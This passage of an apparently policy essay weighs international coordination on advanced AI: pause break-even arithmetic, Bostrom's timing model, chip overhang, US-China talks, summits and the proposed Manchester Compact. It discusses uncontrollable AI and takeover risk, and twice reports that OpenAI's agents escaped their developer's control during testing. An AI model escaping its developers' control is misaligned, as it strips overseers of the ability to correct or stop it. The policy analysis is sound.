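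Mengesha calls global coordination "unrealistic under current conditions" because rival states distrust one another, companies hide what their systems can do, and details of weaknesses can help attackers. He would start with registries in single countries, groups of laboratories, and pairs of allies such as the United States and Britain. Their procedures would need to be compatible, but not identical, so that the groups could connect later. He argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, which is persuasive for emergency planning. A registry could still fail, since companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out or persuade the authority to leave out the most inconvenient emergencies. It would also do little against a superintelligence that people could no longer stop.

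### Where one gap is enough

Whether many separate authorities can deal with a danger depends mainly on whether its effects stay local and whether people can recover from a mistake.

| Danger | Are many centres enough? |
|---|---|
| Unfair or faulty AI in public services | Yes, because countries can correct mistakes and copy better rules |
| Job losses | Mostly, since each country can choose its own taxes, benefits and training |
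| AI-assisted hacking | Mostly, if countries share warnings and repairs |
| Engineered diseases | Only if suppliers everywhere screen orders or medical defences are very good |
| An AI that nobody can control | No, because one developer could endanger everyone |
| A permanent seizure of power | Usually, unless one centre gains a decisive lead |

For most of these dangers, a worldwide authority would add little to what shared warnings and compatible standards could achieve, and it would bring the risks that Caplan and Hayek describe. Uncontrolled AI is the clearest exception because everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant, as with the wall around Hirshleifer's island. Even so, a worldwide rule would only have to bind those able to build the dangerous system. As long as only a few companies in the United States and China can do that, the two governments could enforce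 the rule through an agreement and inspectors with no other powers. If better training methods let thousands of groups build such a system, enforcing the rule would require the kind of authority that Kant and Thiel feared.

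## The objection that waiting costs lives

Even a fair, well-enforced worldwide agreement could lead to deaths if it delayed AI that would have cured people. In an October 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI "will cost lives" and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", according to Fortune (2023). Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, also expect it to make poor countries much richer.

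*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more careful case. Its author would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The essay attributes nearly a billion deaths to the longer delay, although at today's death rate the total would be 600 million at most. With either figure, it is easy to compare the deaths a delay would cause with the deaths it would be expected to prevent.

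### The break-even for people now alive

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a share *f* of those deaths. A one-year delay then costs 60 million × *f* lives. If the delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by *d*, it saves 8.2 billion × *d* lives on average. It therefore saves lives on balance if

*d* > (60 million / 8.2 billion) × *f* ≈ 0.73% × *f*.

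If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay must lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. The essay's one-year delay easily meets this standard, but its ten-year delay would save lives on balance only if AI would prevent less than about 14% of deaths.

Cures would take time to reach people, since new drugs need trials and factories. This lag doesn't much reduce the number of lives lost to delay, because delaying AI by a year pushes the whole schedule back by a year. So *f* should be the share of deaths AI would prevent once its cures were in wide use.

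Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the threshold. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while the average person would lose 40 to extinction, the threshold would fall to a quarter, about 0.18% × *f*. But if AI could reverse ageing, an 85-year-old who died just before it arrived would lose as many years as a child, and the threshold would return to about 0.73% × *f*. The objection is therefore much stronger if AI will cure ageing than if it will only produce better cancer drugs.

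### Bostrom on when to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing, and compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would give people more years on average as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

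Bostrom then considers how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. The delay that gives people now alive the most years is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the risk at the start and *r* is the rate at which it falls (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). People die at a rate of *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one.

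Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 2.5%, which gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But only 0.73% of people die each year, because most people now alive are young. His model therefore makes short delays look more than three times as deadly as they would be. The last column of the table below uses the actual death rate in the same formula.

| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay in Bostrom's model | Best delay at today's death rate |
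|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

The longest delays in the last column are overestimates, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is much closer to a decade than to eight months.

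Each additional year of delay reduces the risk by less. In that example, the first year removes 2 points of risk and the tenth removes 0.8. The eleventh removes slightly less than 0.73 points, so that year of delay would no longer save lives on balance if AI could prevent every death. If the risk halved each year, delay would stop saving lives on balance after the fourth year.

The timing of a pause matters too, because Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In a fuller version of his model, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months after AGI becomes available, then by 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause in this model often lasts between a few months and a little over a year. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

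That advice assumes that the main danger begins at launch, but OpenAI's agents escaped in July while the company was still testing them. If a superintelligence could do the same, building one quickly would be dangerous even before launch.

### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later. If future people count as much as the living and outnumber them ten to one, the threshold for a year's delay falls from 0.73% × *f* to about 0.07% × *f*. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support far more than 10^23 lives. If those lives count equally, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify a very long delay.

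Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other catastrophes that AI might prevent, such as an engineered pandemic. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined. Suppose the other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and AI would remove them. A year's delay would then lower the total risk only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

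The accelerationist essay expresses doubt that anyone can predict effects over billions of years. It also argues that an AI that killed humanity might build its own civilisation, in which case the loss would be eight billion people rather than the whole future. Even if that is right, the break-even calculation for people now alive still holds, because it counts only those eight billion.

Bostrom doesn't think the interests of living people settle the matter. Replying to readers of the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't endorse this perspective all things considered, but that it might be part of a more complex view. One reader had objected that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom also neglects what living people want. He suspects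 that most would refuse even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. People may reasonably refuse a gamble that raises their life expectancy, especially if they care about their grandchildren. But as Bostrom points out, the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain by gambling, so most of the harm from waiting would fall on them.

### Would people have to do without AI?

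Delay does the most harm if people lose all the benefits of AI while they wait. Most proposals would let them keep using existing systems, so *f* should include only the deaths that more advanced AI would prevent and existing AI would not. The Institute for Progress proposes slowing automated AI research only after that research passes a danger threshold. Companies would then move computing power and staff to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

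The essay's author, answering a reader, doubts that specialised medical AI would be enough, because cures also depend on factories, supply chains and hospitals. AI that could do many kinds of work would help more, though the author adds that this usefulness also makes it risky. The dependence of cures on so many kinds of work is a good reason to expect a long halt to lead to more deaths, but a halt on new models would still leave today's general-purpose agents, which can already do a great deal of useful work.

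### Would the extra time make AI safer?

Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, found faults and fixed the next version. The essay argues that AI is improving in the same way and that a pause would mostly interrupt the process. Learning this way, like the trial and error of Ostrom's fishers, works only for faults that people survive. People could also keep learning from existing models during a pause.

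Still, slowing down can raise the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of using a powerful model, which adds up month by month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. A slower developer spends longer with each dangerous model but still has to make the same advances. In Gan's scenario, a rule limits research on more capable AI to 7.7% of a laboratory's computing power. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. In ten versions of the scenario where safety research works, rules of this type lower it by 15 to 71 points.

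Gan again assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the potential gains from delay are unusually large. Still, the scenario shows that the value of delay depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. If it works as well as Gan's main scenario assumes, a laboratory could spend 7.5 months entirely on safety research, then resume development while keeping a large share of its computing power on safety. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 8%. Customers would lose about half the value of AI services over two years, but only 4.1% over five.

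### Chips and ideas that pile up

A pause on new models might not stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas. When the pause ended, developers could use this accumulation, which researchers call an overhang, and AI might advance more suddenly than if nobody had paused. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause.

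The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence by ten years. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the "dry tinder" objection to this plan applies to ideas as well as chips. Under the plan, companies publish their new methods, and a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who cheated could start using all the banned methods at once and might have superintelligence within a week.

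Accumulating chips could also undermine an agreement before it was due to end. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader had paused if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six if it started cheating two years later. Each side would have less time to respond to cheating, so both would have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to at least one side. Verified safety research by both countries would delay that point to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would delay it to about 32.

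Past technologies offer some reassurance that a pause would not lead to sudden progress afterward. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs and found no good example of an imposed pause followed by rapid catching up. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and the record rose very quickly for two years after a jet-powered car broke it in 1963. AI Impacts suggests that rapid catching up is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and researchers move to other fields, and suppliers lose customers.

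Unlike AI, however, none of those technologies could speed up its own development. If temporary bans tend to last, that supports another of Bostrom's worries, that a worldwide pause might become permanent because there would be nowhere left for development to continue.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that the rebound is a side effect, so we shouldn't presume that it outweighs the benefits of the pause. That is a sensible starting point, but *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a pause that failed to reduce the risk could leave the world worse off, with more chips and less political will for another attempt. It still considers a simple slowdown probably better than nothing.

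Governments could reduce the problem by raising a limit gradually instead of ending it all at once, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests. Developers could then learn from each model before training a much larger one. Making fewer chips would help too, but it would leave people with less computing power to run existing AI.

### Which forms of coordination cause delay

Many forms of coordination don't slow development. The last column below shows how far each would have to lower the chance of extinction to save lives among people now alive, if advanced AI would prevent every death. The figures for longer delays are rough because they are multiples of the yearly figure.

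| Form of coordination | Delay | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings and DNA screening | None | Almost none |
| More computing power for safety, taken from customers | None, but fewer AI services | Depends on the services lost |
| An extra month of testing | 1 month | 0.06 points |
| A short joint pause | 1 year | 0.73 points |
| The AI Futures Project's plan | 10 years | 7.3 points |
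| A long halt | 20 years | 15 points |

MacAskill's joint project might even bring advanced AI sooner.

If the chance of extinction is 10%, a 20-year halt can't meet this standard, and a ten-year delay would have to remove nearly three-quarters of the risk. If AI would prevent only a fifth of deaths, the ten-year delay would need to remove only 1.5 percentage points. A long halt therefore makes most sense to people who think the danger is well above 10%, expect AI to prevent fewer deaths, or give weight to future generations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks to benefit from the growth.

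The case for a short pause needs much weaker assumptions, and Bostrom thinks an agreement might make one possible. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous AI was about to appear, neither could easily stop alone. But both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

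## Who would decide, and what governments have agreed so far

A joint pause would need particular governments and companies to agree to it, because humanity as a whole has no government and nobody can sign a treaty on its behalf. Critics therefore object that people who say "humanity should coordinate" aren't addressing anyone who could act on the advice.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman develops this objection in his October 2026 review of Maas's book. Chesterman found the word "we" more than 400 times in its 600 pages, but no mention of an architect who might build the institutions it discusses. That "we" includes governments and companies that may have little reason to use their power for a common goal. In the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law by 2030, but only "called on" companies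 to respect human rights.

Officials within a single government can also disagree on policy. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Trump administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI while its officials were divided. Policies change with elections too. The Biden administration restricted exports of some advanced models in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule.

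Governments signed the Montreal Protocol for their own reasons, not on behalf of humanity, and the ozone layer is recovering, which benefits everyone. A global agreement can work if enough of those who could cause the harm have a reason to hold back. For the most dangerous AI, that currently means two governments and a few companies.

Governments can also control companies when they want to. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to the model, and the company withdrew it from the public altogether. The government later lifted the restriction. Supporters of an agreement still have to answer Chesterman's objection by saying which governments and companies would act, and what each would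 gain.

### Rules made by two countries

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to estimates from a UN scientific panel reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover most of the leading AI projects while giving no say to the just under four-fifths of the world's people who live elsewhere.

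Poorer countries have had little say so far. About a hundred states are outside all seven leading AI initiatives, and many of them worry at least as much about exclusion as about dangerous AI. The organisers of a UN meeting in July 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group that put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups prioritised safety.

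Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice many countries face between closed American systems and Chinese ones that anyone can download, neither of which they develop or fully control. The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed how quickly these countries could lose access. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of an American-led group on chip supplies wanted reassurance afterwards that they could keep using the leading American models.

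How much the lack of consent matters depends on what the United States and China agree to. If they promised each other not to let AI redesign itself without supervision, they would restrict only their own companies, and other countries would be safer while giving up little. If they also banned everyone else from training large models, as MIRI's plan for a halt requires, they would be imposing rules on people who had never accepted them. Other countries could then call the agreement discriminatory, as India calls the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

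### The American claim of sovereignty

The American government objects that worldwide rules would take decisions away from it. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, the Trump administration takes this position because it thinks international bodies would slow innovation, promote values it does not share and give China more influence.

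But a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty. The United States let Russian inspectors visit its missile bases under New START and lets international inspectors visit its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it was free to leave either treaty. An AI agreement on similar terms would bind it only while it chose to stay in. Without an agreement, an AI that escaped from a foreign laboratory could harm Americans whose government had never consented to the risk. The sovereignty objection is much stronger against an authority that could rewrite its own rules and that no member could leave.

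American policy also puts pressure on other countries' sovereignty. According to CSIS, a 2025 executive order aims to spread the use of American AI technologies, standards and governance models worldwide. Countries could refuse to buy American AI, but one that ran its hospitals and ministries on it would depend on rules it did not help write.

Many developing countries support the UN process on grounds of sovereignty. They wanted governments to help shape the UN's scientific panel, while many Western states preferred independent experts. China supports the UN partly for its own advantage, since rules made by consensus would dilute American influence.

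Kratsios's position depended partly on his view of the danger, since in the same speech he called existential risk an "ideological fixation". A year later, the administration he serves agreed with China to set up a channel for AI emergencies. Its position on global governance has not changed, but it no longer treats every international arrangement on AI risk as unnecessary.

### Four summits

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023. None of the texts they produced is legally binding.

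| Summit | Main result | Who held back |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate | Neither the United States nor China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would take | China did not sign the governments' statement on severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries endorsed open, inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain |
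| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Neither the United States nor China |

The most specific promise came from 16 companies, including one from China. In Seoul, they promised to set the level at which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether a model exceeded it. Some missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their policies.

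After Bletchley, the summits focused less on danger. Chesterman reports that many attendees thought the Paris meeting was more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI. India then emphasised how countries would share the benefits of AI. This shift made the summits more useful to countries without leading AI companies and helped keep the United States and China involved, but it moved the meetings further from agreeing on any limit on dangerous systems.

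The most durable result is the government institutes that test models. Britain and the United States set theirs up around the time of the Bletchley summit, and both governments later dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. By May 2026, the American institute had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In November 2024, institutes from several countries formed a network that did not include China.

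Companies take part in the American tests voluntarily. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, but explicitly rules out any compulsory licence. The institutes have given governments much better information about what AI can do, but not an agreed point at which a developer must stop.

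### The United Nations and its rivals

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. No earlier government meeting on AI had included so many countries. The United States sent working-level officials, and a White House adviser spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

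The Dialogue can't make rules, and it leaves out military uses of AI. Its chairs' summary calls for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries. A second meeting will take place in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair a separate scientific panel, which has 40 members and a three-year mandate. The panel's first report warns that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The chairs still declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work.

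That was probably a sensible choice for a panel that needs both American and Chinese readers to trust it. A panel can help build agreement on the danger, which is one of the main things missing for an AI treaty. But experience with climate change suggests that agreement won't be enough, since emissions kept rising for decades after scientists agreed on the main facts.

The Geneva meeting also produced a plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect the many existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Chatham House thinks the Dialogue cannot impose limits on the United States or China, but could help other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica wants countries to share basic terms, risk categories and incident-reporting methods by 2027. This would be useful because governments can't learn much from one another's accidents if they define accidents differently.

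Chesterman sees some value in starting with shallow commitments that many states accept, which is partly how human rights norms grew during the 20th century. His account of autonomous weapons is less encouraging. Governments have discussed them at the UN since 2014, but arguments over what such a weapon is and what "meaningful human control" requires have held up the talks. The states most able to deploy these weapons have tended to be the least willing to make even non-binding commitments. If the same pattern holds for advanced AI, a UN majority could easily agree on limits that neither the United States nor China would accept.

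China is building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and at a Shanghai conference a year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among specialists who doubted its importance. It had no Western members and few African ones, and some of the specialists saw it more as a display than as a set of clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download.

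Pax Silica, the American-led group on secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Its founding declaration is not binding either. Neither group limits what anyone may build. Some of the specialists feared that the two groups together would push countries into two camps, making a worldwide agreement harder to reach.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they achieved little. Singer (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted relief from export controls.

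Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons and did not make it conditional on the other doing the same. The two governments had negotiated only when and how to announce it.

Singer thought talks had a better chance in 2026 because China was taking extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab had begun testing models for such risks, and an Anthropic co-founder considered its results similar to Anthropic's. American models had also found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models seemed likely to do the same soon.

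Trump and Xi have met three times since then. The two governments described the results differently each time.

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups | A dialogue between the two governments on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | An "AI" dialogue and a channel for incidents |
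| Shenzhen, November | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

The Washington meeting produced the most practical result. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. But the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

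Berkowitz notes a more serious gap: nobody has made clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither government has said publicly whether it would have to report a case like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough, but some experts valued the new working groups because they could stop problems from escalating. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. These steps could matter a great deal if an AI-assisted attack looked like the start of a war, but they would do little to slow an AI race.

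After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He calls this one of the main achievements of the trip in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control, not that they had agreed to do so.

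If both presidents made the promise, it covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is vaguer. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and later of major military operations, and the later wording might leave out small drones that choose their own targets. An officer could also approve a hundred targets an hour and technically take part in every decision. Even a strict rule about weapons would not stop a company from losing control of an AI in its own laboratory.

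On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow regulation to stifle AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference matters because a president who objects only to globalist rules might still accept strict American ones, or a deal with China alone.

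The United States also tightened its chip controls that week to make it harder for Chinese companies to rent its computing power abroad. Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. That would make a modest exchange easier, but China would also have to agree to keep them separate, and in 2024 it did not.

MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from each country to use the talks to explain how they test models and reduce risks, not to negotiate. Each government would then do what it thought best, whatever the other did. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should go further and aim for some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

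Sharing information without bargaining could be enough if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each does best by cooperating as long as the other does, because they mainly need to trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government could learn everything about its rival's safety work and still do better by racing, so the talks would have to lead to a limit with some penalty for breaking it.

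### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to turn some of these ideas into an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" for the proposed Manchester Compact:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
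3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can trust that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could turn the guardrails on openness and independent checks into specific duties fairly soon. For example, they could set a deadline for reporting incidents and specify which experts may examine a model and what they may see. The fourth guardrail is too general to enforce as it stands.

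The first guardrail is the most important and the most ambiguous. It might require a halt if it means that nobody may build an AI until they can show that people will remain in control of it, given the AI Security Institute's doubts about current safety techniques. But it may only state a hope, in which case it requires nothing. None of the four guardrails limits computing power or capabilities, so the standards the institute is due to publish before this month's G20 summit in Miami will matter more than the guardrails' wording.

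Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British effort needs the support of the United States and China. Such an effort might involve new AI oversight bodies, which the American government has already said it opposes. Stan's *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press other G20 members not to create them. The G20 works by consensus, so one determined member can keep almost anything out of its declarations. Britain could partly avoid this problem by relying on existing testing institutes.

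Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, while Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight. One reason to wait is that British rules alone would not bind laboratories in California or Hangzhou. But waiting lets the most reluctant G20 member influence when Britain acts. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, and a British law could show other countries how reporting and independent checks work in practice.

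In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible development. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as commitments to a human-centred approach. The companies agreed on them in about two months, much faster than governments usually reach agreements. Voluntary principles are easier to agree on partly because a company can abandon them when they become expensive.

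### What people say they want

Public support would make an agreement more legitimate and might make it more likely. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 76% wanted international laws to be part of it. The questions were about AI in general, so the results show broad support for international rules but not for any particular limit on superintelligence.

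In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition with China, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules, and 9% chose faster development.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

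These results are hard to dismiss, especially since one of the sponsors is mainly interested in keeping America ahead. But people can easily accept the condition "until it is safe" when a question doesn't mention what they would give up. Neither question included the possibility that China might secretly continue if the United States stopped, or the number of years people would wait for new medicines. Support would probably fall if they did. People may also care about AI without voting on it, in which case politicians can safely ignore them.

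The Future of Life Institute published its poll alongside a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

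The list shows that concern about superintelligence crosses political lines, but the statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or which public's support would be needed. If Americans approved of building superintelligence and Indians did not, somebody would have to decide whose view counted, which is the problem Chesterman raises with the word "we".

### Progress or a substitute for limits?

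Governments have made real progress with the shallowest forms of coordination and almost none with the deeper ones.

| Form of coordination | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exchange of information | An agreed American–Chinese dialogue and incident channel, a UN scientific panel and a network of testing institutes |
| Common standards | Voluntary company policies, with British proposals on the way |
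| Agreed prohibitions | Statements on human control of nuclear weapons and, by the American account, of major military operations |
| Verified limits or a halt | None |
| A joint international project | None |
| A world authority | None |

International agreement has advanced slowly compared with the technology. The UN panel estimates that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, it would have grown to between about 40 and 600 times its earlier level in the 37 months since the Bletchley summit. Governments did not agree in that time on any international limit on how capable an AI system may be.

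It is harder to show that talks have taken the place of limits, because that would require a government that was willing to accept a limit but settled for talks. The American government doesn't fit, because Trump opposes strong regulation with or without talks. China supports cooperation but has not offered to restrict its own leading models under inspection. Britain is the most plausible case, since it is delaying a law while it seeks an agreement.

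Talks could still help governments reach a deal quickly later, as years of discussion did for the 1963 test ban, if officials used them to work out definitions, inspection methods and draft terms. If officials only repeated that humans should remain in control, they would have little ready when their leaders wanted a deal.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could tell their officials to define the incidents that each country must report, starting with any AI system that escapes its developer's control. The United States could accept this without dropping its objection to global governance, because it would not require a new oversight body. It would also commit both governments to disclose something they might prefer to hide, which none of their published AI agreements clearly does.
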